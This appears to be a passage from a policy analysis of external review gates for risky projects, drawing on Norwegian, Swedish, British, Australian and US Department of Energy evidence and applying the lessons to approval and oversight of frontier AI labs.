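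A flag still raises the chance that a plan is unsafe from 5% to 14%, and a clean review lowers it to about 2.6%. But an approver who stops every flagged plan will stop more than six safe plans for each unsafe one. That is worthwhile if the harm from an unsafe plan is more than about six times the loss from stopping a safe one. For a model that could cause a catastrophe, the harm to society could easily be that large. However, a lab that expected to bear only a tenth of the harm would find stopping flagged plans worthwhile only if the total harm were more than about 63 times the loss from stopping a safe one.

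At first, an approver may take flags too seriously. Kahneman and Tversky found that people give too little weight to how common an outcome is and match their predictions to their impression of the case, so an alarming report can make danger seem more likely than it is. After several stopped plans turn out to be safe, the approver will probably start to discount the warnings, which lowers the model's third factor, the chance that the approver acts on a flag. Suppose reviewers become more cautious and find 80% of knowable faults instead of 60%, but the extra false alarms reduce the approver's chance of acting from 0.5 to 0.3. The chance of a catch then drops from 0.21 to about 0.17.

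An approver at a public regulator may instead lean toward delay. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, on a website critical of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), argues that the agency has reason to delay new drugs. An approver inside an AI lab has less reason for caution, because much of the harm from a bad plan would fall on outsiders.

More gates also mean more false alarms. If each of three gates independently flags 20% of safe plans, 49% of safe plans get at least one flag. Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* summarises earlier research which found that adding steps in a series reduces wrong approvals but increases wrong refusals.

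A second check on flagged plans has the opposite effect. If an independent team with the same error rates re-examines the 220 flagged plans, it flags 56, including 18 that are unsafe. The share of correct flags rises from 14% to 32%, but the second team clears 12 unsafe plans that the first team had caught. An approver can reduce the risk from these misses by treating a single flag as a reason for more tests or narrower access, and stopping a plan only when both teams flag it.

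### What a veto changes before the review

The model so far assumes that the plans are fixed. In practice, developers who expect a review change what they propose and how much they test. Carpenter and Ezell study this behavior under approval regulation, in which a regulator requires a firm to test a product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. In the best-known example, FDA drug approval, a firm must test a molecule on animals and then on people, and submit a large file of results before it may sell the drug.

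Testing and the veto strengthen each other. The regulator usually wants more evidence than the firm would want for its own decision, so the firm tests more. The firm also has reason to follow the regulator's methods and keep a good reputation, because its future profits depend on getting later products approved. An advisory review without a veto gives a developer less reason to do any of this.

The veto also affects which products reach the regulator. In a 2007 model by Carpenter and Ting, a firm knows more about its product than the regulator does. It can run experiments that both can see, then submit the product, test further or give up. The regulator can deter the worst products but cannot screen out those just below the standard. Firms with good early results submit soonest, while those with worse results may keep testing to improve their record. A long series of tests can therefore be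 a sign of a doubtful product as well as of a careful developer.

Carpenter and Ting also collected data on 16,723 drugs that had reached human trials in the US system. Firms submitted only 2,789 of them for approval. The FDA's veto does not explain the whole gap, because firms also drop drugs for commercial reasons and the fate of some drugs was still undecided. But a count of the FDA's refusals alone would miss most of the drugs that never reached the market.

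Deterrence can also make a gate look worse than it is. If developers drop their worst plans because they might be vetoed, and the unsafe share of plans falls from 5% to 2%, only about 6% of flags will be correct. An approver might conclude from that record that the reviewers were useless, even though the gate had already prevented more than half of the unsafe plans.

A stricter standard does not always produce more testing. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a developer who pays for research and profits from approval whether or not the product is good. The developer stops when the results are strong enough for approval, or so poor that more research does not seem worth the cost. If the approver can keep asking for more evidence, the developer gives up earlier. The approver does better by committing in advance to a somewhat more lenient standard, which encourages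 the developer to continue.

For AI, this is an argument for publishing the pass mark before testing begins. But in the simple model, rejection is harmless, which is roughly true of an abandoned drug. A lab that gives up on releasing an AI model may still use it internally, and someone may steal its weights.

### Doubts about an "FDA for AI"

People continue to call for drug-style approval, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's models (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the conditions that make drug approval work yet exist for frontier AI.

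One difficulty is defining what needs approval. A drug is a particular molecule, so data from thousands of patients all concern the same product. But developers and customers keep changing an AI model after release, so a regulator would have to decide when a changed model counts as a new product and whether earlier tests still apply. US officials faced a related question in July 2026, when it was still unclear which models a planned voluntary review would cover, according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026).

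The risks of AI are also harder to measure. Drug regulators know many of the likely harms, such as liver damage, and can estimate their probability from large trials. With AI, experts may be able to name a harm but not estimate its probability, and there may be other harms that no one has thought of. In the three-factor model, this means fewer faults are knowable at the gate.

Regulators also need to see the tests. Drug trials involve hospitals, funders and outside scientists, so they are hard to hide, but an AI lab can test a model privately and keep poor records. Even the FDA struggles to enforce some of its requirements. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs it approved in 2008, which found that five years later firms had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies.

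Finally, a developer might train a model without telling the regulator, or train it in another country. The three-factor model leaves this out because it assumes that every plan reaches the gate. If only 80% of unsafe plans reach it, the chance of catching one falls from 0.21 to about 0.17. Carpenter and Ezell note that frontier training needs so much computing power that regulators may be able to detect it, but cheaper methods could bring in more developers and make training harder to detect.

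They do not conclude that approval is impossible. Drug approval took most of a century to develop. A US law of 1906 let the government inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but regulators gained a veto only in 1938, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. AI regulators could likewise start with lighter rules and learn from them. The authors acknowledge that some AI disasters might be so severe that there would be little chance to learn from them.

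*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a different pattern for gates, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. A developer planning a training run above a set amount of computing power would first need authorisation, which would cover the schedule, the expected capabilities and the security measures. During training, the regulator would set requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. Approval would come with continuing safety duties and conditions on use.

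This design answers some of Carpenter and Ezell's doubts. The regulator would know about the model before it existed, watch the training and see the tests, and the security measures would apply even if the developer never released the model. However, *Certified Safe* acknowledges unsolved problems, including how to write a complete set of requirements and how to design reliable experiments for them. It also warns that developers might use models internally without permission, and that computing power may be a poor way to decide which models need review.

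*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes putting independent examiners inside AI companies, modeled on US oversight of large financial institutions and nuclear power plants. Examiners present during testing would depend less on what a lab chose to report, but they would still need tests that could reveal the danger and an approver willing to act on the results.

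## Statistical studies of reviewed projects

If outside reviews catch bad plans, reviewed projects should on average turn out better than similar projects without a review. Researchers have tested this mostly in Norway, where the scheme began on a known date and produces forecasts that can be compared with final costs. Their studies measure cost and sometimes delay. Neither these studies nor the American and British records discussed below measure safety. For AI labs, the studies are relevant to the narrower question of whether outsiders can correct what insiders tell a decision-maker.

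The three governments assigned reviews largely by cost or risk rather than at random, so reviewed projects differ from the others from the start. Researchers can instead compare large projects from before and after a scheme began, but they have to separate the effect of the reviews from other changes in those years.

### Norwegian roads before and after review

Odeck, Welde and Volden (2015), in *The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns*, compared 40 Norwegian road projects large enough to need a cost review under the rules of 2000. Eighteen had estimates from 1993 to 1999, before the reviews began, and the other 22 had estimates from 2000 or later. The researchers adjusted for inflation and calculated how far each final cost was above or below the budget.

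| | Before review (18 projects) | After review (22 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Average final cost against budget | 13% above | 11% below |
| Range | 23% below to 71% above | 47% below to 20% above |
| Share of projects over budget | 72% | 27% |
| Average budget, in 2012 prices | 779 million kroner | 1,314 million kroner |

A gap this wide would be very unlikely if the two groups had the same true average. The worst overrun also fell, from 71% to 20%. Safety reviews exist mainly to prevent rare disasters, so the worst case matters more to AI labs than the average. However, 40 projects are too few to show much about rare events.

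A project can stay within budget because it costs less or because its budget is bigger. After 2000, road projects came in under their estimates by about as much, on average, as they had exceeded them before. Odeck and colleagues conclude that the road authority had begun to inflate its estimates to avoid overruns.

The evidence that budgets were padded is weaker than it looks. The budget in this comparison is the P85 figure, which should exceed the final cost 85% of the time, so an average underspend is expected. About 15% of the later projects should have gone over budget, but 27% did. The comparison still doesn't show that roads became cheaper to build. If budgets before 2000 contained a smaller reserve for unexpected costs, enlarging the reserve would have reduced overruns even if every road had cost the same.

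#### Consultants against the road authority

Odeck and colleagues also compared the consultants' cost estimates for the reviewed projects with the road authority's own. On average, final costs were 3% below the consultants' estimates and 11% below the authority's. The researchers had expected the authority's estimates to be more accurate, because it had built far more roads.

This is the most direct evidence that outsiders can improve on an estimate by people who know the subject better, but it is fragile. A difference of this size would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and the consultants could see the authority's estimate when they made theirs. The objection about P85 figures also applies here, since the best ceiling is not the one closest to the final cost.

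The consultants' estimates were generally the lower ones, so they were mostly correcting excess caution. At an AI lab, the more worrying error would be insiders understating a risk, and the comparison gives little evidence that outsiders would catch it.

#### Other reforms in the same years

The roads agency was changing while the reviews were being introduced. Odeck (2014), in *Do reforms reduce the magnitudes of cost overruns in road projects?*, studied 1,045 road projects across two reorganisations of the agency. The second split off road construction and opened it to full competition, and overruns and delays then fell sharply among larger projects. Competition could therefore explain some of the improvement that the 2015 study attributes to review.

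Odeck and colleagues tried to rule out such explanations by looking at projects of other sizes. Projects below 100 million kroner had no external review, and their average overrun stayed at about 11% for the smallest group and about 7% for the middle group. Projects above 100 million went from 9% over budget to 4% under.

That last group mixes reviewed and unreviewed projects. Removing the projects in the main comparison leaves 29 in each period that were too small for review. The published averages imply that their overrun fell from about 7% to about 1.5%. Overruns fell by about 24 percentage points for the reviewed projects and by about 6 for the other large projects. If competition and other changes helped both groups equally, the reviews would account for the remaining 18 points.

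The true effect could be smaller, because competition may have helped the biggest projects most. It could also be larger if, as Odeck and colleagues suspect, the reviews improved unreviewed projects too, since the agency estimated all its larger projects in the same way. The data don't show which is right, but they make it unlikely that review had no effect on budgets.

### Reviewed projects across the Norwegian government

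Later studies cover railways, buildings, defence and IT as well as roads. *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance* (2022) examined 96 projects under the scheme and found that about a quarter exceeded their budgets. *Cost and schedule performance in large government projects* (2024) extended the sample to 111 projects, which on average finished 5% below budget.

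The 2022 paper credits both external review and better estimating methods. Norway introduced the two together, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the reviews. Comparing Norway with other countries is also misleading, because Norwegian overruns were modest before the scheme existed. Odeck and colleagues cite a study of 620 road projects from 1992 to 1995, most of them small, that found an average overrun of 7.9%. They suggest that pressure from Norway's auditor general had kept overruns down.

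Norwegian budgets come with probabilities, which allows a stricter test than the average. If the forecasts were right, about half of all projects should exceed the agency's P50 target, and 15% or slightly more should exceed parliament's ceiling, which is a little below P85. *Nytt fra Concept-programmet* (Volden, 2025), a presentation of the Concept Research Programme's results, reports that 58% of the 111 projects exceeded the target and 27% exceeded the ceiling. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap for the ceiling. Budgets were therefore somewhat too low even after an outside review. Parliament may have caused some of the error, because it does not have to follow the consultants' advice.

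The share of completed projects that went over the ceiling has also grown. It was 20% among the first 40 that researchers counted, about 25% among 96, and 27% among 111. Volden describes the trend as negative. The 2024 paper warns of trouble among large projects still under construction, which will enter the statistics only when they finish.

Projects did worse on time than on cost. They finished ten months late on average, but a few very late defence projects raised that figure, and the median delay was two months. Only about a third met both their cost and schedule targets. One possible explanation is that review mainly improves what the reviewers measure, since the consultants prepare their own cost estimate. It is also easier for an agency to save money by cutting part of a project than to make up lost time.

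A project can also keep to its budget without being worthwhile. Volden reports that the average economic return of 360 Norwegian road projects has fallen over five decades, especially since 2000, even though changes in the official assumptions favoured the projects. The main causes are smaller savings in travel time and rising construction costs. The reviews did not reverse this decline, though they probably did not cause it.

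Much of this research comes from people close to the scheme. The Concept Research Programme, which depends on Ministry of Finance money, funded the 2015 road study, and Volden, who co-wrote it, now leads the programme. Its researchers have still published many unwelcome findings, including most of the evidence on how costs change before parliament votes.

### Cost growth before the budget

All these results depend on which estimate counts as the starting point. *Kostnadskontroll i prosjekters tidligfase*, a 2025 report by Welde, Aass and Haaskjold on cost control in early planning, summarises a study that compared the final costs of Norwegian roads with three earlier estimates. Final costs were 1% above the agency's approved target, 38% above the figure in the national transport plan and 53% above the first figure given to parliament. The samples differ, with 31, 21 and 15 projects, but most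 of the cost growth clearly happened before the official budget existed.

An early outside review did not stop cost estimates from rising. Welde and colleagues cite a 2019 study of 27 projects in Norway, whose estimates rose by an average of 43% between the first external review, which covers the concept, and the second, which covers the budget.

Suppose a tunnel is estimated to cost 1 billion kroner at the first review. The estimate then grows by 43%, parliament approves 1.43 billion, and the tunnel opens 5% under budget at about 1.36 billion. The tunnel counts as a success in the statistics, although it cost 36% more than the estimate the cabinet used when choosing it. If the cabinet had known the true cost, it might have chosen a ferry instead.

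*Construction cost performance under quality-gated framework* (2021) followed 110 Norwegian road projects from initial estimate to final cost, checking the figure at each main milestone. Costs rose by only 5% on average, and deviations were smaller after the review scheme began, with a few exceptions. The 5% figure doesn't necessarily contradict the larger ones, because an "initial" estimate can be the first number a politician mentioned or the first one an agency calculated properly. The paper also found that a project's size and location affected its costs, which is a problem for any before-and-after comparison where the later projects are much bigger.

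Projects below the review threshold would make a useful comparison group, but there is little evidence on them. *Feeble project mandate equal higher cost?* (2019) examined 19 government building projects that were too small for external review, costing roughly €7 million to €75 million. Their costs rose by 30% from the pre-design estimate to completion. The costs of reviewed projects have risen at least as much during planning alone, so this increase does not show that the lack of review harmed the smaller projects.

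#### A target for the planning stage

Norway tightened the rules in 2017. Besides keeping the change log, a project must now have a formal cost target while the agency is still developing the plan. In a sample of 12 later projects, estimates fell by an average of 3% between the two reviews, whereas estimates for the earlier 27 had risen by 43%. However, part of the decrease came from making several of the 12 projects smaller.

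Welde and colleagues studied the new rule using 12 interviews and cost data from 20 road, rail, IT and building projects. By the end of detailed planning, estimates averaged only 3% above the target. Three quarters of the logged changes raised costs and 18% lowered them. The reductions came mainly from decisions to change the scope or the technical solution. Interviewees said the target had a disciplining effect.

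The study had no comparison group of similar projects without a target. The agency also sets the target some time after the cabinet has chosen the concept, so any growth in between does not count. Many of the logs did not record who had made a decision or what it would cost.

For an AI lab, the equivalent of a budget is the level of risk it has said it will accept. A lab could pass every review by relaxing this limit shortly before each gate. To judge its record of passes, an outsider would need to know when the lab set each limit and how often the limit had changed.

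### Norway and Sweden

Sweden is a partial check on the Norwegian results. It also requires reviews during planning, but no ministry there runs an external review scheme like Norway's. *Governance regimes for large transport infrastructure investment projects* compares the two systems using documents and ten interviews. In both countries, reviews raised early cost estimates. The paper concludes that Norway avoids some overruns largely because it anticipates cost growth and sets bigger budgets, and that neither country has managed to keep out projects whose costs exceed their benefits. With only ten interviews and no statistical model, the paper is better evidence of how the systems work than of how large their effects are.

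*Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) compared final costs with estimates made at the final decision for Swedish transport projects completed from 2004 to 2022, and found that the two were close on average. Earlier work by Eliasson, summarised by Welde and colleagues, found that costs grew by 69% during planning and by 1% after the decision.

Swedish projects therefore also stayed close to budget on average, without Norway's form of review. This weakens the case that external consultants are the reason Norwegian budgets are accurate. Setting the budget only when the plan is nearly complete may achieve much of the same result. But the two countries differ in other ways, and Sweden has its own checks, so the comparison cannot show that the consultants are unnecessary.

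Accuracy late in a project is of little use if nobody acts on it. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Large and systematic cost increases in government infrastructure investments* (2021) found that 142 projects in the national transport plan had become 39% more expensive on average in four years, and that such increases mostly occur during planning. The office's *Cost control in infrastructure investments* reports that the government very rarely stops a project once it is in the plan, although the planning system is supposed to let it reconsider. In the three-factor model, this is a case where the fault is knowable and someone has found it, but the approver does not act.

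Jordal, Samset and Whist (2018), in *Statlige KS-prosjekter som har stoppet opp*, tracked Norwegian projects that had stalled after entering the review scheme, including some that the government rejected, a ministry put on hold or the proposer withdrew. Studies of final costs leave out such projects because they have no final cost, yet stopping a bad project may be the most useful thing a review does. Removing the worst plans would also improve the average of those that remain, even if the reviewers' estimates were no better than anyone else's.

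### An exempt office at the US Department of Energy

Large programmes within the Department of Energy can be compared with one another. The Office of Science builds accelerators and research laboratories, a second programme builds facilities for nuclear weapons work, and a third cleans up contaminated sites. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, narrowed its high-risk listing of the department's contract management to the second and third programmes because the Office of Science had made progress.

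In January 2011 the US Department of Energy (DOE) exempted its Office of Science from the department's project management order. In a memo, *Office of Science is Exempt from DOE Order 413.3B* (2011), the office's director attributed the exemption to "past and current project performance" and warned staff that losing it would harm the office's reputation and burden future projects.

Rules that applied to all three programmes cannot by themselves explain why the Office of Science did better. It may have had easier projects, since nuclear facilities need extra safety approvals and a clean-up team may not know what is in the ground until it digs. It may also have reviewed its projects better. Independent review continued under the exemption. The requirements attached to the memo kept design reviews by teams from outside each project and yearly reviews by the office's own assessment staff, and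 the department's central project office still had to check or re-estimate the cost of projects of $100 million or more.

Such exemptions also distort later comparisons. If programmes with good records earn lighter oversight, lightly reviewed projects will tend to have better results even when review helps every project that gets it. Similarly, if regulators let AI labs with good safety records skip some gates, someone who later compared the labs might wrongly conclude that gates make models more dangerous.

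### What British ratings can and cannot show

The UK publishes a rating for most of its largest projects every year. NISTA (2026) covered 189 projects in its *Major Projects Annual Report 2025-26*, with a combined lifetime cost of £924 billion. At the end of March 2026 their delivery confidence ratings were as follows:

| Rating | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 29 | 15% |
| Amber | 109 | 58% |
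| Red | 34 | 18% |
| Exempt | 17 | 9% |

Each project's owner submits a rating every quarter. The report uses that rating unless NISTA has actively supported or independently reviewed the project in the previous six months, in which case it uses NISTA's rating instead. The totals therefore combine outside judgements with owners' opinions of their own projects, and they cannot show how strict the reviewers were.

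Changes from year to year are also hard to interpret. The number of red ratings rose by three while the portfolio shrank from 213 projects to 189, so the red share rose from about 15% to 18%. But only three of the 42 projects that left during the year had red ratings, so their departure raised the red share even if no remaining project got worse. New projects also tend to start with lower ratings, because their scope and costs are still uncertain. In April 2026 the government cut the portfolio to about 80 projects, which will make the next set of ratings even harder to compare.

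The projects that left provide limited evidence about outcomes. Departments reported that 26 had delivered their objectives. Seven closed early, eight no longer met the criteria for inclusion and one was replaced by another project. Of all the projects that left, three were rated red, 21 amber and 17 green, and one was exempt. At least three of the seven early closures were therefore rated amber or green, since only four of the projects that left were red or exempt. An early closure is not always a failure, because a government may drop a sound project when its priorities change. A department's report that its own project succeeded also does not show whether the project met its original cost and date.

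To find out whether ratings predict outcomes, a researcher would need the reviewers' own rating at a fixed gate, kept separate from the owner's. They would then have to follow every project to its end, including those that left the portfolio, and compare the final cost, date and benefits with the plan the approver saw. NISTA has begun using an AI tool, the Early Warning System, to flag projects whose ratings are at risk of turning red. Accurate flags would show that the tool can predict ratings, but they would not test whether those ratings predict how projects turn out.

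Even a complete record would be ambiguous, because NISTA gives extra help to projects rated red. If the help works, the project finishes well and the rating looks like a false alarm. A reviewer's warning about a model would also look like a false alarm if the lab then fixed the model, so researchers would need to record what the lab changed after each warning as well as how the model turned out.

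## What auditors found: mandate, follow-up and independence

Published ratings cannot show whether outside reviews work, but public auditors in several countries have examined the review systems themselves. They interviewed project staff, checked records and asked what happened after a bad report. Most interviewees valued the reviews. However, many projects missed compulsory reviews, and project owners could often decide for themselves how to respond to the findings.

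### Compulsory reviews that projects missed

The National Audit Office's *Assurance for high risk projects* (2010) assessed the UK system about nine years after Gateway reviews began. By March 2009 the Office of Government Commerce had completed 1,228 reviews of high-risk projects. The auditors estimated each review cost about £40,000, including project staff time.

Although the reviews were mandatory, some projects missed gates. The Treasury clearly stated the office's mandate, but the office did not enforce it because departments were responsible for their own projects and spending. In practice, departments could choose whether to follow the guidance.

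The Australian state of Victoria adopted the UK process in 2003 and made it compulsory for high-risk projects. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office, in *Planning, Delivery and Benefits Realisation of Major Asset Investment*, counted almost 500 reviews of around 240 projects, or about two per project in a process with six gates. Some projects had probably not reached the later gates, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Cowan, in *Victorian agencies bypass mandatory project reviews*, reports that the auditors found no agency that had completed all six stages in ten years. The state's Department of Treasury and Finance had monitored the programme poorly and done too little to identify high-risk projects.

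The reviews that took place in Victoria seem to have been sound. The auditors praised the department's guidance and its selection and training of reviewers, and agencies said the reviews helped them. The main weakness was in getting projects to undergo review.

Australia's federal government ran a separate programme, which carried out 150 reviews of 46 high-risk projects in its first five years, according to the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) report *Administration of the Gateway Review Process*. Government Career's *ANAO gives tick to Gateway Review Process* reports that the ANAO found officials had implemented the process effectively. That finding concerns how well officials ran the reviews and does not establish that the projects turned out better.

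Projects could also avoid scrutiny by underrating their own risk. Project owners told the National Audit Office in 2010 that people could manipulate the UK's risk self-assessment, and the Office of Government Commerce was not confident that it knew about every project that might need a review. An AI lab could avoid review in a similar way if it decided for itself whether a new model was different enough to need one.

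The way an agency classifies its work can have the same effect. In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Department of Energy's policy for nuclear cleanup did not require reviews by offices outside the cleanup programme, although the department required them for construction and equipment projects.

#### Leaving early

UK projects could also leave central oversight before anyone had checked the results. The National Audit Office's *Projects leaving the Government Major Projects Portfolio* (2018) examined the 302 projects that left the portfolio between April 2011 and September 2017. It found that 176 of them (58%) had no exit review to confirm that the project was operating and producing benefits.

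Sometimes groups of projects left the portfolio together. In early 2012 the central authority agreed to remove 38 defence projects, partly to reduce the Ministry of Defence's reporting burden and partly because some projects had merged. In early 2015 the Department of Health successfully lobbied to remove its hospital construction projects, because hospital trusts had become responsible for them. The construction company Carillion later faced large losses on contracts that included two of these hospitals, before it collapsed. The Cabinet Office was monitoring Carillion as a supplier, but the central project reviewers were not scrutinising the two hospitals. Further reviews might not have prevented the losses, but they would have given reviewers another chance to notice problems.

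The authority tightened its rules in November 2016. Projects now normally need an exit review before they leave, and they can leave with a poor rating only in exceptional cases. The auditors found that exit reviews had become more common.

### What happened after a bad rating

In 2010 the National Audit Office found no red-rated project that had stopped because of a Gateway review. Red ratings may still have had an effect, since an owner can fix a project instead of stopping it. But the department responsible for the project decided whether to stop or fix it, and the project team itself usually recorded whether it had followed the recommendations. A few departments had begun to give that task to internal auditors or specialist units.

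The government responded to these findings in 2011 by creating the Major Projects Authority, which had a mandate from the prime minister. The authority had no power to stop a project, but the Treasury now needed a review before each funding decision. In 2012 the National Audit Office concluded that the link to funding had made departments more disciplined and that reviews had influenced decisions to end some projects.

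Nobody systematically tracked whether departments carried out the recommendations. Owners had to justify rejecting a recommendation, but they could accept one and then do little about it.

The funding link also depended on the Treasury using the findings. Its working-level staff engaged well with the authority, but senior officials from its public spending group attended only two of the authority's six board meetings between April and December 2011. The auditors had expected stronger support from senior officials.

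The authority had much more to oversee than its predecessor, and fewer people to do it:

| | Before the authority | 2011-12 |
|---|---|---|
| **Central staff** | 45 | 28 |
| **Projects in the portfolio** | About 40 | 205 |
| **Gateway reviews in the year** | 137 | 129 |
| **Estimated yearly cost of central assurance** | £8.3 million | £6.3 million |

The cost given above is for 2008-09, and the staff and review figures are for 2010-11. The authority expected about a fifth of its projects to take up three quarters of its staff time. Concentrating on the riskiest projects makes sense with so few people, but it makes an error in the initial risk assessment matter more.

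A project could also earn a good rating after lowering its target. In the National Audit Office's 2018 report, one government programme planned to build 575 mobile phone masts for £150 million, covering 60,000 homes and other premises. It later cut the target to 40 masts and built 75 for £36 million, reaching 7,199 premises. The exit review rated the project green against the new plan. Reducing the target may have been sensible, since the original had proved unattainable, but readers could not tell from the colour alone how much the project had shrunk.

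### Whether the reviews helped

In a written answer to Parliament in January 2004, Paul Boateng, a Treasury minister, said that Gateway reviews brought "a significant improvement in likelihood of success". He cited an internal assessment but gave no figures (Hansard, 2004).

Six years later the government still could not measure how the reviews affected project outcomes. It mainly asked project owners each year how much they valued the reviews. When the National Audit Office asked people involved in projects about central assurance, 96% said it added something beyond the departments' own checks, but 68% felt it had not picked up problems in time. People may value a review for the preparation it requires or the advice it gives, even if it finds some faults too late.

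The auditors said reviewers might miss problems because Gateway reviews were short and tended to rely on opinion, and because none of the central reviews explicitly tested for the common causes of project failure listed by the Treasury. They found cases in which Gateway reviewers had missed such causes.

Cost was a stronger argument for the system. Central assurance cost about £8.3 million a year, while the 42 projects in the main portfolio spent £10.5 billion. The auditors calculated that if assurance helped reduce the projected overrun on major defence projects by a tenth, it would save about £500 million. Reviews therefore need only a small effect to pay for themselves, but this calculation isn't evidence that they had one.

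By 2012 reviewers were looking more closely at evidence on time, cost and quality, but the National Audit Office found that they often still relied on figures in the project's business case without examining the detail behind them. The government had also not followed the 2010 recommendation to measure what assurance achieved, so the authority could not tell which kinds of review deserved more of its limited staff time.

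GAO reached mixed conclusions about independent reviews at the US Department of Energy. In 2007 it found that the department's projects had not substantially improved, even though the department had begun to require independent reviews at critical decisions. A year later it found that more frequent independent peer reviews had contributed to the good record of the department's Office of Science by identifying problems before they affected cost, schedule or technical goals. GAO based this judgement on an audit rather than a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the frequency and quality of reviews matter as well as whether they are required.

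GAO still recommends outside reviews. E&E News' *DOE falling short on oversight of advanced nuclear* reports that GAO has proposed them for advanced nuclear projects, partly because officials can be too optimistic about a project's chance of success.

### How the Department of Energy applies its rules

The Department of Energy's review rules are among the most detailed of any government's, but its approvers do not always apply them. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) examined 21 statements of need approved at CD-0 for large cleanup projects and found that 11 broke the rule against naming a solution. One statement said a particular waste treatment system "must be built".

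Officials explained that in some cases they had already agreed on a solution with regulators, and in others they were repeating an earlier design that had worked. Some expected a later study of alternatives to correct any early bias, but that did not always happen. At a nuclear waste site in New Mexico, the first document called for a new ventilation system. The later study rated an option that used existing infrastructure higher, but the department chose the new system. The site was under pressure to reopen after a radiological accident, and officials acknowledged that projects usually benefit from more time to consider alternatives.

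Under the rules GAO examined, two departmental panels reviewed projects of $750 million or more before CD-0, but smaller projects did not have to go before either panel. Neither panel included experts from outside the department. GAO recommended adding outside experts who had no stake in the project and could not profit from its choice of solution, and the department agreed.

#### Fewer reviews

Meanwhile, the department was trying to reduce its review requirements. In March 2025 the Secretary of Energy ordered changes that would allow more delegation of approval for projects up to $300 million and limit independent reviews of projects between $300 million and $1 billion to certain critical decisions. GAO's *DOE Project Streamlining*, published in July 2026, examined 80 active projects at national laboratories and nuclear weapons sites. It found that 41 could be exempted from most required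 independent reviews, though the cost estimates required by law would remain.

Officials expected the changes to save money and let reviewers concentrate on troubled projects. GAO warned that the department might discover problems later and have less reliable cost and schedule estimates. It was too early to tell what the changes had done, and the department had not set specific goals for judging them.

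Some officials had told GAO that the Secretary's instructions would end compulsory peer reviews between gates. Order 413.3C, which the department approved about three weeks after GAO's report, still requires them, but only for projects of $300 million or more, up from $100 million.

The department has agreed that by September 2027 it will compare streamlined projects with similar projects under the ordinary process. The choice of projects could distort this comparison too, because when the Office of Science delegated approvals to its laboratories, it excluded eight projects for reasons such as poor performance, staff shortages, technical complexity and nuclear hazards.

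Reviews also need staff. NOTUS's *The Energy Department Is Failing to Meet Oversight Requirements, Congress' Watchdog Says* reports that the Energy Department no longer employed any of the independent staff Congress had required it to hire to assess the cost of expensive energy projects before construction. The department said another office could do the work, but that office had lost about 60% of its staff in 2025.

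### How independent the reviewers were

Reviewers can work outside a project team and still depend on it for money, information or future work. The audits describe several such ties but rarely establish whether a tie changed a review's conclusions.

#### Who chooses the reviewer and the approver

The UK's central office arranged the teams for high-risk Gateway reviews, which made it harder for project owners to pick sympathetic reviewers. But even an independent reviewer is less useful if the approver has a stake in the project. In April 2025 the Office of Science gave the directors of nine national laboratories the power to approve critical decisions on 20 projects. The directors work for the contractors that run the laboratories, so the same organisation can now manage a project and decide whether it may continue. Office of Science officials told GAO that the directors already reviewed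 the same documents and that federal approval duplicated their work.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, disagreed. Its lawyers advised that approving these decisions was an inherently governmental function that the agency could not give to people outside the federal government.

Contractors can also influence a project before its first gate. Contractors took part in planning before CD-0 at 10 of the 15 cleanup sites GAO surveyed. One expert told GAO that contractors paid to plan a project have a reason to explore solutions that could bring them profit. GAO reported that a departmental working group recommended in 2014 that program offices analyse alternatives independently of the contractor responsible for construction. Order 413.3C requires such an analysis before CD-1, but by then a contractor may already have helped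 define the problem.

#### Who pays

The National Audit Office argued in 2010 that assurance is independent only if its funding is independent of the project. The UK did not fully follow this principle, since the Office of Government Commerce had begun charging departments for the consultants on Gateway teams in April 2008. Departments bore about £5.3 million of the £8.3 million yearly cost of central assurance, including the time of their own staff.

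A department that pays for reviews has a reason to want fewer or shorter ones. The danger is greater if it can also choose the reviewer, because a consultant who wants more work then has a reason to please it. The UK reduced that danger by arranging review teams centrally, and the auditors reported no case in which payment had softened a review.

#### Who receives the report

By 2010 the head of the Office of Government Commerce was writing to a department's accounting officer and to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee after a red Gateway rating. According to the ANAO, the central unit that ran the reviews in Australia's federal programme received a copy of every final report.

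In 2012 the National Audit Office reported that the energy company Shell had assigned full-time assurance experts to high-risk projects. The experts were independent of the project team, reported to the board and could order another review immediately. They knew the project well and had access to people senior enough to overrule its managers.

#### Where the evidence comes from

An independent team may have to rely on information that the project produces. Many reviews of the Department of Energy's cleanup projects used cost and progress data from the contractors' own systems. The department had let some contractors run those systems with known deficiencies for years, according to the Energy Communities Alliance's *GAO Report Recommends Oversight Overhauls for DOE Projects*. Even a careful reviewer could reach the wrong conclusion from such data.

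A narrow scope can also shield the organisation that commissions a review from scrutiny. If reviewers look only at the contractor, they may miss a fault in the department's supervision. In 2024 GAO recommended that the cleanup office develop guidance for examining the government's own management of projects.

A reviewing office's place in the hierarchy matters too. In 2010 GAO warned that putting the Department of Energy's new cost review office under the office that managed the department's finances might limit its independence and its access to skilled staff.

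#### A small pool

In 2010 the UK had 628 people accredited to review high-risk projects. Just over three quarters were civil servants, but only 38 of those civil servants could lead a review, compared with 119 consultants. Civil servants accounted for only 51% of the days reviewers worked in 2008-09. The National Audit Office found that the system relied on volunteers and gave them and their departments too little reason to take part.

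Five organisations supplied 60% of the civil servants who carried out reviews that year. People in a small professional circle may review one another's projects or meet again in later jobs, which could make them reluctant to write a harsh report. The auditors did not test whether it did.

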